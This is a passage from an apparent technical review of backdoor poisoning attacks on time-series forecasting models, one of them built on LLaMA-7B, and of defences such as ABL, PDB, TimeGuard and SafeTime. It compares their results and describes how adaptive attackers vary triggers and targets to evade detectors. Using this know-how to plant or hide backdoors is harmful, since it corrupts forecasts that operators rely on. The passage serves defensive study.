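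Dilution is therefore most harmful when the clean channels move together, because averaging can't cancel their shared variation. This may be one reason the filters sometimes did better on Weather, whose 21 channels record different quantities, but it wouldn't explain why they still failed there against BackTime.

Shared movement is an even bigger obstacle for spectral signatures, which look for the direction of greatest spread. A rough calculation can use the forecasts in place of the last hidden layer, since a forecast is usually a weighted sum of that layer's activations. In the traffic example, the hump on 107 channels shifts the forecast by a squared distance of 47 squared standard deviations. Only 3% of windows contain the whole hump, so it adds about 0.03 × 0.97 × 47 = 1.4 to the variance. If all the sensors rise and fall together with a standard deviation of s, their shared movement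 adds 4,296 × s², which exceeds 1.4 when s is above 0.018, or 1.8 vehicles.

The direction of greatest spread would therefore reflect the backdoor only if K-means produced clusters in which overall traffic levels differed by no more than about two vehicles. Poisoning every channel would raise that limit only to 3.3 vehicles, so ending the dilution would not be enough. This estimate could be too pessimistic if the hidden layer amplifies the trigger, as it does in classifiers. There is less reason to expect this in a forecaster, because the trigger only has to add a small hump to the forecast, whereas in a classifier it has to override everything else in the image.

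The most direct evidence of dilution comes from distances between raw windows, not from activations. On the Weather dataset under the BackTime attack, Nguyen and colleagues found that poisoned windows were unusually close to their nearest neighbours on the attacked channels, while the clean channels showed a very different pattern. Their own defence also stopped working when they made it select whole windows instead of individual channels. Testing the three activation filters one channel at a time would show how much of the filters' failure is due to dilution, but Nguyen and colleagues did not do this.

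### Different architectures, different activations

Activations can be used to score channels separately only in some forecasting architectures. SimpleTM has a separate vector for each channel, although later layers mix information between channels. FEDformer and TimesNet start by combining all the channels at each time step into one vector, so none of their activations corresponds to a single channel.

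This difficulty would remain even if the attacker poisoned every channel. Flattening the penultimate layer gives a list of sensors in one model and a list of time steps in another, so the distance between two windows means something different in each. Flattened activations can also be very long, and Le and colleagues warn that in high-dimensional spaces the nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equally distant, which makes ranks unreliable. The late layers of image classifiers tend to group inputs by class, but researchers know much less about what forecasters' hidden layers represent.

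The same filter can therefore affect each model differently. Under BackTime on PEMS03, filtering with spectral signatures raised SimpleTM's target error from 9.1 to 14.0 and FEDformer's from 10.8 to 11.2, but lowered TimesNet's from 22.7 to 20.5. SimpleTM's separate channel vectors may have helped, but on Weather the filter lowered SimpleTM's target error from 15.3 to 15.1.

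## Can the backdoor be isolated or displaced while the model is being trained?

A defender who controls training can watch how quickly the model learns each example. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and a later method called ESTI use this information to isolate examples that look poisoned. The proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) trains the model to respond to a second trigger, which the defender controls, and does not try to find poisoned examples. The two isolation methods usually fail on forecasters. Of the ten adapted defences that act before deployment, PDB has the highest average scores on PEMS03, but it leaves the attacker's backdoor in the model.

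### Isolating what the model learns first

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL; Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) comes from the group that developed NAD. The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss of clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images always fell much faster, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data.

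Deleting the low-loss images at that point doesn't solve the problem. Some poisoned images still have a high loss, and some attacks work with as few as 50 poisoned images. By the 20th pass, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore splits a training run of 100 passes into two stages:

1. Isolation (20 passes). Minimise the average of sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, where ℓ is an example's loss and γ is a threshold of 0.5. Above the threshold this is ordinary training. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples get stuck near the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to drop through it. At the end, set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
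2. Unlearning (80 passes). Minimise the average loss on the remaining examples minus the average loss on the isolated ones. The minus sign means that the model gets steadily worse at predicting the isolated labels, a procedure known as gradient ascent.

Most of the poisoned images stay in the training set during the second stage and continue to reinforce the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned 10% of the images and the defence isolates 1%, at least nine-tenths of the poisoned images remain. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning still works because all the poisoned images share one target class, so breaking the link between trigger and class for a few images also breaks it for the rest. Even with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, isolating 1% of the images reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%.

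ABL needs no clean data, yet it beat NAD in the original tests. The table gives average percentages.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, NAD | Attack success, ABL | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 20.4 | 7.7 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| GTSRB | 99.4 | 19.2 | 7.3 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet subset | 99.6 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 |

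It did less well against the Blend attack, which still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that a trigger mixed into the whole picture is harder to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar patterns. Forecasting models could have the same problem, since BackTime's triggers are designed to look like ordinary fluctuations.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) later reported much less favourable results for ABL against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned. ABL cut the success rate of four attacks to almost zero, but the other three succeeded at least 95% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. Average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.1%. Isolating the wrong images would produce this all-or-nothing pattern, because the second stage would then unlearn clean images and leave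 the backdoor in place.

### A version for time series classification

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) merged the two stages in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*. Their method, E2ABL, attaches a small second output branch to the early layers of a classifier. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple enough task for a shallow network to learn.

The second branch first trains alone for a few passes on all the data. E2ABL then scores each example by how its loss changed from pass to pass:

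score = (L₂ − L₁)/1² + (L₃ − L₂)/2² + (L₄ − L₃)/3² + …

The squared divisors give early drops in loss the most weight. An example with losses of 2.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 scores −1.65, while one with losses of 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2 scores only −0.64, even though both end at the same loss. E2ABL treats the 20% of examples with the most negative scores as suspect, and repeats the split after every pass. The second branch continues to train on the suspect examples with their original labels. The main branch trains on the other examples, plus the suspect ones with corrected labels. The defender discards the second branch when training ends.

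Jiang and colleagues report that E2ABL achieves higher clean accuracy and lower attack success than existing defences, on both images and time series classification. Label correction allows the method to treat a fifth of the data as suspect, since a clean example flagged by mistake can still be useful. Correction would be harder in forecasting, because the model would have to reconstruct the readings that the attacker overwrote rather than pick the right label from a short list. Nguyen and colleagues did not include E2ABL in their comparison.

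### Splitting by density and setting a trap

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* that poisoned images don't always look like outliers. Their method, ESTI, trains backdoor-sensitive models alongside a benign one and uses them together to split the data into clean and suspect parts. It then trains a "trap model" on the suspect part, with the attacker's label replaced by a separate trap class. When the trigger appears, the model should choose the trap class instead of the attacker's.

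In the forecasting version, Nguyen and colleagues split the windows by forecasting loss. They choose the threshold from a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram made by placing a small bump at every observed loss and adding the bumps together. If clean and poisoned examples have clearly different losses, the curve has two peaks, and the dip between them is a natural threshold. If the losses overlap, the curve may have only one peak, and any threshold is then arbitrary.

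The trap is harder to adapt to forecasting because a classifier can have an extra class that means "suspicious", while a forecaster can only output forecasts. The published description of the adaptation doesn't specify which future values the trap model learns to predict.

### Why the loss gap closes

Both methods depend on poisoned examples having a different loss from clean ones. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the two losses for FEDformer on Weather data poisoned by BackTime. Within the first few training passes, the loss on poisoned windows converged with the loss on clean windows. They averaged over the attacked channels only, so the unattacked channels can't have hidden a gap. The result covers one forecaster, one dataset and one attack, but there are good reasons to expect the same elsewhere.

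One reason is that learning the backdoor lowers a forecaster's loss very little. A ten-class classifier that guesses has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, and learning the trigger reduces the loss on a poisoned image from there to nearly zero. A forecaster that always predicts the average has a smooth L1 loss of only about 0.42, if the data are standardised and normally distributed. Most of the improvement comes from learning that the next readings will be close to the latest one. This also helps with forged futures, because the target pattern stays within 0.4 standard deviations of the baseline. In the traffic example, a model that repeats the baseline has a loss of only 0.031 on the seven forged steps. Forged values make up 17% of the future part of the window (seven of twelve steps on 107 of 358 channels), so learning the target pattern perfectly lowers the loss over that part by about 0.005.

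BackTime tends to poison times that are hard to predict, which can cancel even that, because the genuine values in those windows probably have a higher loss than usual. If their loss is more than 21% above average, a poisoned window has an above-average loss even when the model predicts every forged value exactly, so a filter that looks for unusually low losses would miss it.

Because windows overlap, each event appears in more than the seven windows that pair the full trigger with at least part of the target. In another 15, the forecaster must predict forged values before its input contains the whole trigger, which should make these windows harder to predict than clean ones. Another 12 have forged values only in their histories. A single event can therefore produce windows with low, high and ordinary losses, so no loss threshold cleanly separates poisoned windows from clean ones.

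Loss also separates poisoned data from clean data imperfectly in image classification. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) examines DBD, a defence that first learns features without using the labels and then splits the data by loss. With cross-entropy alone, the losses of clean and poisoned images overlapped strongly. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the prediction and the label in the formula, separated most of the images, but a few poisoned ones still had a low loss, and the model relearned the backdoor from them. Reverse cross-entropy also needs class probabilities, which an ordinary forecasting model doesn't produce.

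### ABL and ESTI on forecasters

These are the PEMS03 averages over the three forecasters:

| Attack | Clean error, undefended | Clean error, ABL | Clean error, ESTI | Target error, undefended | Target error, ABL | Target error, ESTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.6 | 19.6 | 19.9 | 17.8 | 19.1 | 17.2 |
| Manhattan | 17.7 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| FreqBack-TSF | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
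| BackTime | 17.6 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 15.9 |

Ordinary forecasts got worse in every case, and the backdoor hardly changed. Average FDER ranged from 0.462 to 0.509 for ABL and from 0.454 to 0.532 for ESTI, so a defender would often have done better without either defence. ESTI also took more than four times as long as ordinary training (9,054 seconds versus 2,134).

ABL's failure may be partly due to its threshold, γ. Nguyen and colleagues write that they replaced the loss function and otherwise followed the original procedure, which would leave γ at 0.5. A cross-entropy loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the labelled class a probability of 61%, but a smooth L1 loss of 0.5 on standardised data means an error of a full standard deviation, which is worse than always predicting the average. The isolation stage would then stop the forecaster from learning much. If they did keep this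 value, ABL is worth retesting with a threshold suited to forecasting.

Even with a better threshold, the windows with the lowest loss may not be the poisoned ones. On PEMS03, 1% of the training set is about 157 windows, and many of the easiest to forecast are probably from quiet nights, when traffic barely changes. Gradient ascent on those windows would damage night-time forecasts without affecting the backdoor. If a poisoned window were correctly isolated, unlearning it would also make the model unlearn the real traffic in it.

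ESTI did succeed in a few cases. Four of its 36 individual results have an FDER above 0.7:

| Forecaster and data | Attack | Clean error before | Clean error after | Target error before | Target error after | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTM, Weather | FreqBack-TSF | 7.76 | 7.90 | 19.2 | 210.4 | 0.946 |
| FEDformer, Weather | Manhattan | 8.78 | 8.57 | 22.1 | 102.2 | 0.892 |
| SimpleTM, ETTm1 | Random | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 4.14 | 0.853 |
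| FEDformer, Weather | Random | 9.28 | 9.08 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.715 |

The top result shows that loss-based isolation can stop the model from producing the attacker's chosen forecast while barely reducing clean accuracy. But a trap that works as designed could produce the same target error by making the model give a different wrong forecast for triggered inputs.

None of these successes was against BackTime, where ESTI's best score was 0.646. On Weather, ESTI strengthened BackTime's backdoor in FEDformer. Target error fell from 8.0 to 4.9 and clean error from 9.6 to 8.9, so the model got better at both the attacker's task and normal forecasting, yet its FDER is a neutral 0.500. In TimesNet on Weather, ESTI raised clean error under the Random attack from 16.7 to 30.4. A defender without the trigger cannot know in advance which of these outcomes to expect.

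ABL scored above 0.7 only once, on SimpleTM with Weather data under the Random attack, where target error rose from 18.9 to 35.3 and clean error rose only from 7.7 to 7.9.

### Planting a second backdoor

PDB avoids the problem of finding poisoned windows. Wei and colleagues point out that the defender has a "home field" advantage, because the attacker can only alter data while the defender controls training. The image version works as follows:

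1. Take a set of clean images, equal to 10% of the training data, and stamp a defensive trigger on each.
2. Change each label y to h(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes. Class 3 becomes class 4, and the last class becomes the first.
3. Train on the whole poisoned dataset plus the stamped images.
4. In use, stamp every incoming image, let the model classify it, and reverse the shift.

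The training loss has three parts:

loss on the received data + λ₁ × loss on the stamped images + λ₂ × loss on stamped images with added noise

Wei and colleagues set both weights to 1 and showed the model each stamped image five times per pass, to make the defensive backdoor stronger than any the attacker might have planted. They also gave the trigger a pixel value of 2, outside the 0 to 1 range of real pixels, so that an attacker can't reproduce it in an ordinary image.

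If an image contains both triggers, each is linked to a different class, and the model can predict only one. On CIFAR-10, it nearly always predicted the class linked to the defensive trigger. Average attack success over seven attacks fell from 95.0% to 0.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.4%. In tests with three of the attacks, success stayed below 2% whether 1% or 40% of the images were poisoned.

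However, Wei and colleagues state that the attacker can still control the model's output through the original backdoor when an input has only the malicious trigger. The protection depends on the software that stamps the inputs, so anyone who copies the model without that software gets one with a working backdoor.

### The same idea in a forecaster

A forecaster has no classes to rotate, so Nguyen and colleagues shift the numbers instead:

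h(y) = y + δ, reversed by h⁻¹(y) = y − δ

The defensive trigger is a stretch of readings set to −1 on all channels. The shifts tested were δ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in normalised units. In the traffic example, −1 is 100 vehicles below average, and the largest shift is 10 vehicles. With that shift, clean windows stamped with the trigger during training have futures that are 10 vehicles too high. In use, the system stamps each history, runs the model once and subtracts 10 vehicles from the forecast.

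This changes how the two backdoors interact, because numbers can be added together while classes can't. With a defensive term, the two-weight forecaster becomes

prediction = a·x + b·r + δ·s

where s is 1 when the stamp is present. Suppose the attacker's trigger would produce a peak of 390 vehicles. The stamp raises this to 400, the system subtracts 10, and the forecast is 390 again. The defensive backdoor has worked perfectly and the attack has too.

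PDB can therefore suppress the attack only if the stamp also disrupts the trigger detector r. A real network isn't a simple sum, so a long stretch of −1 may well do this. The stamp could also simply overwrite the readings that contain the attacker's trigger. That would fit Nguyen and colleagues' warning that their version unrealistically assumes the defender knows the trigger's length and performs substantially worse when the defender doesn't.

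Overwriting can't be the whole explanation, though. If the stamp only erased the trigger, triggered forecasts would be ordinary forecasts, and their distance from the target should be similar for all three forecasters. Under the Random attack on PEMS03, that distance was nearly six times as large on SimpleTM as on TimesNet. Erasing the trigger would also protect the model only briefly. A stamp over the latest four readings covers the trigger at first, but 20 minutes later the trigger has moved further back in the history than the stamp reaches. Three steps of the target pattern are still to come at that point, and the poisoned training data also contained windows with the trigger in that position.

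Stamping the inputs of a model trained without defensive examples would be a useful check. If target error rose just as much, the second backdoor would be contributing nothing.

### How well PDB works on forecasters

The averages over the three forecasters are:

| Dataset and attack | Clean error before | Clean error after | Target error before | Target error after | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
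| PEMS03, Random | 17.63 | 18.63 | 17.77 | 54.69 | 0.693 |
| PEMS03, BackTime | 17.61 | 18.97 | 14.20 | 22.40 | 0.639 |
| Weather, Random | 11.21 | 12.31 | 14.99 | 91.24 | 0.841 |
| Weather, BackTime | 10.77 | 11.73 | 15.91 | 56.44 | 0.827 |
| ETTm1, Random | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 2.97 | 0.766 |
| ETTm1, BackTime | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 0.648 |

Against BackTime on PEMS03, PDB closed nearly two-fifths of the gap between the undefended target error and the rough baseline of 35.6, about twice as much as fine-tuning. Clean error rose by 7.7%, almost the same as with fine-tuning. Most of the gain again came from SimpleTM, where target error rose from 9.1 to 26.7, compared with 10.8 to 14.5 on FEDformer and 22.7 to 25.9 on TimesNet.

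PDB has a higher average FDER than fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, and than fine-pruning in nine. But its setting was chosen from nine options, and it was given the trigger's length, which the other two methods did not need. Its lead also depends on the attacker's target. When BackTime's target on PEMS03 was an up-and-down curve instead of a cone, PDB scored 0.567, behind fine-tuning at 0.576 and fine-pruning at 0.593, and clean error rose by 15%.

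In harder tests on PEMS03, Nguyen and colleagues found that PDB also worked on a large model and against an attack on every channel. When BackTime attacked all 358 channels, PDB raised average target error from 13.0 to 20.6, for an FDER of 0.690. Against BadTime, which steers long forecasts, it raised target error from 20.9 to 37.9 with almost no change in clean error. On a forecaster built on the language model LLaMA-7B, it raised BackTime's target error from 6.0 to 25.8, while clean error rose from 21.0 to 22.7.

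Training took 44% longer than usual on average, which is modest for a model that a company trains once and uses for months. The need for clean data is a larger drawback. If the stamped windows included forged events, the model would learn that the hump should still appear when the stamp is present, so the defensive examples would help preserve the attack.

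## Do defences designed for forecasting do better?

Two defences built for forecasters suppress BackTime much better than the adapted ones, and neither needs clean data. TimeGuard (Nguyen et al., ICML 2026) chooses which parts of the received series to train on. SafeTime (Obioma et al.) looks for altered channels and rewrites their future values before training. Both look for repetition, because an attacker usually has to forge similar events many times before a forecaster learns from them.

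### How TimeGuard selects its training data

TimeGuard makes a separate decision for each channel of each window. It keeps a mask m, where m(t,c) is 1 if the forecaster may learn from channel c of the window at time t, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

masked loss = [sum over t and c of m(t,c) × ℓ(forecast for c, received future of c)] ÷ [sum over t and c of m(t,c)]

where ℓ is the ordinary forecasting loss. The forecaster still sees the full history of every channel, triggers included. The mask only controls which futures it learns to predict.

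TimeGuard builds the mask in four steps:

1. Backcasting filter. Train a second network for ten passes to work backwards, predicting the history from the future. In each channel, keep the 20% of windows with the lowest error. The attacker designs the trigger to predict the target, and nothing forces the target to predict the trigger, so forged windows should be harder to backcast.
2. Neighbourhood filter. In each channel, keep the 20% of windows that least resemble their nearest neighbours.
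3. Starting pool. Train for ten passes on the windows that passed both filters.
4. Gradual admission. Over the next 90 passes, raise the share of windows in use from 20% to 50%. Each time, shortlist 1.25 or 1.5 times as many windows as needed, choosing those that least resemble the windows outside the pool. Then admit the ones with the lowest loss.

If the two filters were independent, only about 4% of windows would pass both, or roughly 630 per channel on PEMS03. Even at the end of training, the 25% to 37.5% of windows with the closest neighbours can't enter the pool, however low their loss. About 21% of the windows on an attacked channel contain the full trigger and at least part of the target, so this limit could exclude most of those windows.

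The resemblance measure compares two windows x and z from the same channel, each with 12 past and 12 future readings:

d(x,z) = 1 − r(x,z)

r(x,z) = Σ wₖ(xₖ − x̄)(zₖ − z̄) ÷ √[Σ wₖ(xₖ − x̄)² × Σ wₖ(zₖ − z̄)²]

wₖ = exp(−(k − 12)²/8)

Here k runs from 0 to 23, and x̄ and z̄ are the weighted means. This is an ordinary correlation, except that readings near the boundary between past and future get the most weight. A window's score is its average distance to its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours.

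Correlation does not depend on the level of the series, so two copies of a forged event match even if one starts at 200 vehicles and the other at 350. When a window contains a whole BackTime event, with the trigger just before the boundary, the eleven forged readings have 99% of the weight. On PEMS03, each event can match about 470 others.

### The argument that poisoned windows cluster

Nguyen and colleagues support this measure with a theorem about a simpler forecaster, a kernel regression. It predicts a weighted average of all the futures in the training data, and gives a training history xᵢ the weight exp(−λ‖x − xᵢ‖²), so similar histories count most. For a history x with the trigger, let T(x) be the attacker's target. Then

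‖forecast − T(x)‖ ≤ N_b M ε ÷ [N_p exp(−λs²)] + L s

- N_p and N_b are the numbers of poisoned and other training examples.
- s² is the average squared distance between x and the poisoned histories.
- ε is the largest weight that any other history receives.
- M is an upper limit on the distance between the other futures and T(x).
- L limits how quickly the target changes when the history changes.

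The first term limits how far the other examples can pull the forecast away from the target. The second accounts for each poisoned example having its own baseline, and so a slightly different target. Both terms shrink as s shrinks. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that successful attacks tend to produce tight clusters of similar histories, which a defender can look for.

However, the theorem shows only that a tight cluster helps an attack succeed, not that an attack needs one. Suppose half the events use one trigger and half use a very different one. Then s is large and the bound is useless, but the examples that share the current trigger can still pull the forecast to the target. TimeGuard's score would handle this case, since every poisoned window still has close copies. It does worse against noise that differs from event to event, as later tests showed.

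The bound is also loose. If 3% of the examples are poisoned, N_b is about 32 times N_p, so even with identical poisoned histories, the first term exceeds M unless ε is below 1/32. And neural forecasters are not kernel regressions, so the theorem is better read as a motivation for the distance than as a guarantee.

### How well TimeGuard works

These are averages over FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet:

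| Dataset and attack | Clean error before | Clean error after | Target error before | Target error after | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, Random | 17.63 | 17.93 | 17.77 | 104.68 | 0.868 |
| PEMS03, Manhattan | 17.72 | 17.85 | 20.27 | 97.37 | 0.854 |
| PEMS03, FreqBack-TSF | 17.58 | 17.63 | 14.68 | 57.76 | 0.847 |
| PEMS03, BackTime | 17.61 | 18.05 | 14.20 | 39.30 | 0.808 |
| Weather, BackTime | 10.77 | 10.72 | 15.91 | 66.53 | 0.874 |
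| ETTm1, BackTime | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 0.652 |

Under BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised target error slightly above 35.6, roughly the level for a model with no backdoor, while clean error rose by only 2.5%. PDB, the best adapted defence there, had a target error of 22.4 and an FDER of 0.639. TimeGuard has the highest average FDER in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, but on ETTm1 under BackTime it barely beat PDB (0.652 against 0.648) and raised clean error by 14%. It also lost to plain fine-tuning in some individual cases, such as FEDformer on Weather under BackTime, where fine-tuning scored 0.942 and TimeGuard 0.883.

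The target errors near 100 under Random and Manhattan look suspiciously high, as they did for PDB. For Random, the trigger itself may be the cause. Nguyen and colleagues' attack formula inserts the trigger values into the series without adding the baseline. If their code does the same, a Random trigger moves the last four readings close to the channel's average. A healthy forecaster would then predict values near that average, far from a target that continues from the old level, so a very high target error would result from correct forecasting.

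To find out which parts of TimeGuard matter, Nguyen and colleagues removed them in turn on PEMS03:

| Version | FDER, Random | FDER, BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Selects whole windows instead of channels | 0.478 | 0.507 |
| No backcasting filter | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| No neighbourhood filter at the start | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Neither starting filter | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| Later admission by loss alone | 0.607 | 0.586 |

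Without channel-wise selection, TimeGuard does no better than leaving the model undefended. Distance also matters when TimeGuard later admits windows. Removing both starting filters lowers the score by less than 0.02, so a simpler version might work nearly as well, although Nguyen and colleagues call the filters critical.

TimeGuard was also tested against an attacker who knows about it and trains BackTime's trigger generator with two extra penalties, one that makes the target predict the trigger and one that makes poisoned windows differ from each other. TimeGuard still raised average target error from 15.3 to 30.6, with an FDER of 0.744. SimpleTM's target error reached only 22.4, compared with 36.6 under ordinary BackTime.

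Varying the triggers weakened the attack only slightly, raising target error without a defence from 14.2 to 15.3. But every event still ended in the same target pattern, which carries about 60% of the weight in TimeGuard's distance, so a harder test would vary the targets too.

### What the attacker can't vary

Obioma and colleagues start by asking which part of the poison an attacker has to keep. Let X be a history, and let T be 1 if it contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Let Y₀ be the real future and Δ the change that the attacker makes to it. The forecaster then trains on the future Y = Y₀ + TΔ. Their proposition concerns the forecaster f that minimises expected squared error. On histories with the trigger,

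f(X) − E[Y₀ | X, T = 1] = E[Δ | X, T = 1]

where E[· | X, T = 1] means the average over cases with that history and a trigger. The left side is the distance by which the backdoor moves the forecast. The right side is the average forgery. If the average forgery is zero, there is no backdoor.

The result holds because, under squared error, the best forecast is the average future for a given history, and the average of Y₀ + Δ is the average of Y₀ plus the average of Δ. It assumes that the history reveals whether the trigger is present, that the variances are finite, and that the forecaster is flexible enough to reach the true minimum.

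Suppose the attacker adds a hump of 40 vehicles to each target, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 80. Each forged target looks like noise on its own. Averaged over 470 events, the noise has a standard deviation of only 80/√470, or about 3.7 vehicles, so the forecaster learns the hump. A defender who found those events could average them and see the same hump.

The proposition does not provide a way to find them. The average forgery can also depend on the history, for example by pointing up after a rise and down after a fall, so that it cancels out over the whole series. The result is exact only for squared error, but most of the models in these experiments use smooth L1 loss. Obioma and colleagues retrained FEDformer with squared error and with absolute error, and in both cases BackTime's implanted effect was at most 0.018 after SafeTime was applied.

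### How SafeTime finds and replaces forged futures

A traffic series repeats itself every day without any attacker, so repetition alone proves nothing. SafeTime looks for shapes that recur more at certain moments than at the same time on other days. It works in six steps:

1. Find moments when a channel, or a group of channels together, moves in a way that is unusual for the time of day.
2. Take the 24 readings around each moment, leaving out the reading at the moment itself, and average them over the group into a template. Measure how well each channel matches the template.
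3. Flag the channels whose match is unusually high compared with the same time on other days and with other channels. To test a member of a group, rebuild the template without it, so that a channel can't provide the evidence against itself.
4. Predict each flagged channel from channels that are not under suspicion, and check whether the repeated shape remains in the prediction errors. Drop flags that fail this check, and add channels whose errors contain the same shape.
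5. Replace all the training targets of the flagged channels with estimates from the other channels.
6. Train any forecaster in the usual way.

The comparison in the third step is

excess recurrence = average match at the suspicious moments − expected average match after moving each moment by a whole number of days

SafeTime estimates the second term from 200 random sets of shifts. If the series in the traffic example starts at midnight, the forged hump at step 100 falls at 8:20 a.m. SafeTime compares traffic at that time with traffic at 8:20 on other days. The morning rush appears in both and cancels out, leaving the hump. A separate version of the test compares a channel only with its own past to catch attacks on a single sensor.

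For relabelling, SafeTime estimates a flagged channel c at time t from the unflagged channels at the same moment:

estimate(t,c) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ x(t,j)

After excluding the stretches where it found forged events, it fits the coefficients by ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large coefficients. It then uses the estimates for every future of that channel, since it may have missed some events.

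The histories don't change, so those containing a trigger stay in the training data, now followed by an estimate of normal traffic. Training on many such examples probably teaches the forecaster to ignore the trigger. TimeGuard's mask drops suspicious examples, so it doesn't have this effect.

### SafeTime's results and the comparison with TimeGuard

Obioma and colleagues trained six forecasting architectures three times each on three traffic datasets (PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08), Weather and Electricity. SafeTime reduced BackTime's mean implanted effect from 0.644 to 0.013. The same relabelling would have reduced it to 0.011 if the defender had known exactly which channels and times the attacker had altered. Both figures are below the 0.115 measured for models trained on clean data, so SafeTime also suppresses the ordinary response to the trigger.

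SafeTime reduced the effect of TDBA, the attack with delayed targets, from 0.185 to 0.030. The effect remaining from DEBA-MTS and IFBA was at most 0.057, except for IFBA on iTransformer, where it was up to 0.124.

The researchers also ran TimeGuard's official code, with its published settings, on the same poisoned data. The table shows the results for BackTime, averaged over the six architectures. An attack again counts as successful if the triggered forecast is closer to the target than to the truth.

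| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, TimeGuard | Attack success, SafeTime | Clean error, undefended | Clean error, TimeGuard | Clean error, SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.787 | 0.201 | 0.162 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| PEMS04 | 0.707 | 0.240 | 0.198 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| PEMS08 | 0.746 | 0.244 | 0.196 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Weather | 0.880 | 0.692 | 0.112 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
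| Electricity | 0.854 | 0.178 | 0.023 | 611 | 662 | 434 |

The two defences perform similarly on traffic data but differ widely on Weather. SafeTime's developers ran this comparison and had an interest in its outcome. But the target error they measured for TimeGuard on PEMS03, 37.5, is close to the 39.3 that TimeGuard's own developers measured on a smaller set of forecasters.

The Weather result also shows that FDER can make a defence look more effective than it is. TimeGuard raised the average target error on Weather from 31.0 to 50.3. The average errors give an FDER of about 0.69, but the attack still succeeded in 69% of the tests.

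SafeTime lowered clean error by an average of 8.0% under BackTime, because it replaced forged futures that had been making ordinary forecasts worse. TimeGuard raised clean error by 3.9%. Part of this difference may arise because TimeGuard never uses more than half of a channel's windows at once. But under IFBA, SafeTime raised FEDformer's clean error by between 4.7% and 31.6% on four of the five datasets.

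Some of the downside comes from false flags. In the main tests, SafeTime found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels and wrongly flagged 124 others. It also flagged 16 channels in the five original series, which contained no poison. If the statistical assumptions behind its thresholds held, each clean series would have roughly a 0.3% chance of any false flag, but four of the five had at least one. Obioma and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds don't guarantee an error rate.

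Half of those 16 flags were on Weather, which has only 21 channels. Clean error on Weather rose by an average of 4.4%, and by 37% for the Informer architecture. On the other four datasets the average rise was at most 0.22%. The TimeGuard paper reports a rise of 1.8% in a similar check on unpoisoned PEMS03 data. A defender who isn't sure whether traffic data are poisoned can therefore use either method with little increase in error.

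### Attackers who know how SafeTime works

Obioma and colleagues gave their strongest attacker SafeTime's code, its settings and the exact series the defender would receive. The attacker could run the detector on every candidate poison and rewrite the targets on any flagged channel. Some versions of the attack added noise to each copy of the target. Others kept only its average height and varied its shape, which could be flat, rising, falling, humped or late. Across the five datasets, SafeTime still flagged 351 of the 352 attacked channels. The implanted effect was between 0.606 and 0.946 without a defence and at most 0.015 after relabelling and retraining.

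Another version of the attack exploited the gap in the averaging argument. Its forged targets moved up if the channel had been rising before the trigger and down if it had been falling, so they averaged to about zero. Where this attack implanted a strong backdoor (0.552 to 0.703), SafeTime reduced the effect to 0.049 or less.

The detector may catch such attacks because it also responds to triggers. In one experiment on PEMS03, the researchers planted BackTime's triggers at the same moments on all the attacked channels, but without forged targets. SafeTime flagged all 107 channels, although the poison implanted almost no backdoor. Attackers can't easily drop the coordination between channels, because poisoning each channel at different times reduced the attack's effect on an undefended model to below 0.09.

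One adaptive attack succeeded, on Electricity. The attacker restored the 95 flagged channels to their clean values and kept the one that SafeTime had missed. In two versions of this attack, the implanted effect fell only from 0.542 to 0.495 and from 0.565 to 0.559. Target error on the remaining channel was around 97,000, compared with about 1,000 when the attacker used all 96. That channel is therefore probably one of the largest loads in the dataset, and a false forecast for it could matter more than false forecasts for dozens of small loads.

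The researchers also attacked the relabelling step by altering unflagged channels so that the regression would rebuild the attacker's target. This raised the attack's success rate after SafeTime from 0.069 to at most 0.128.

### Where the assumptions break down

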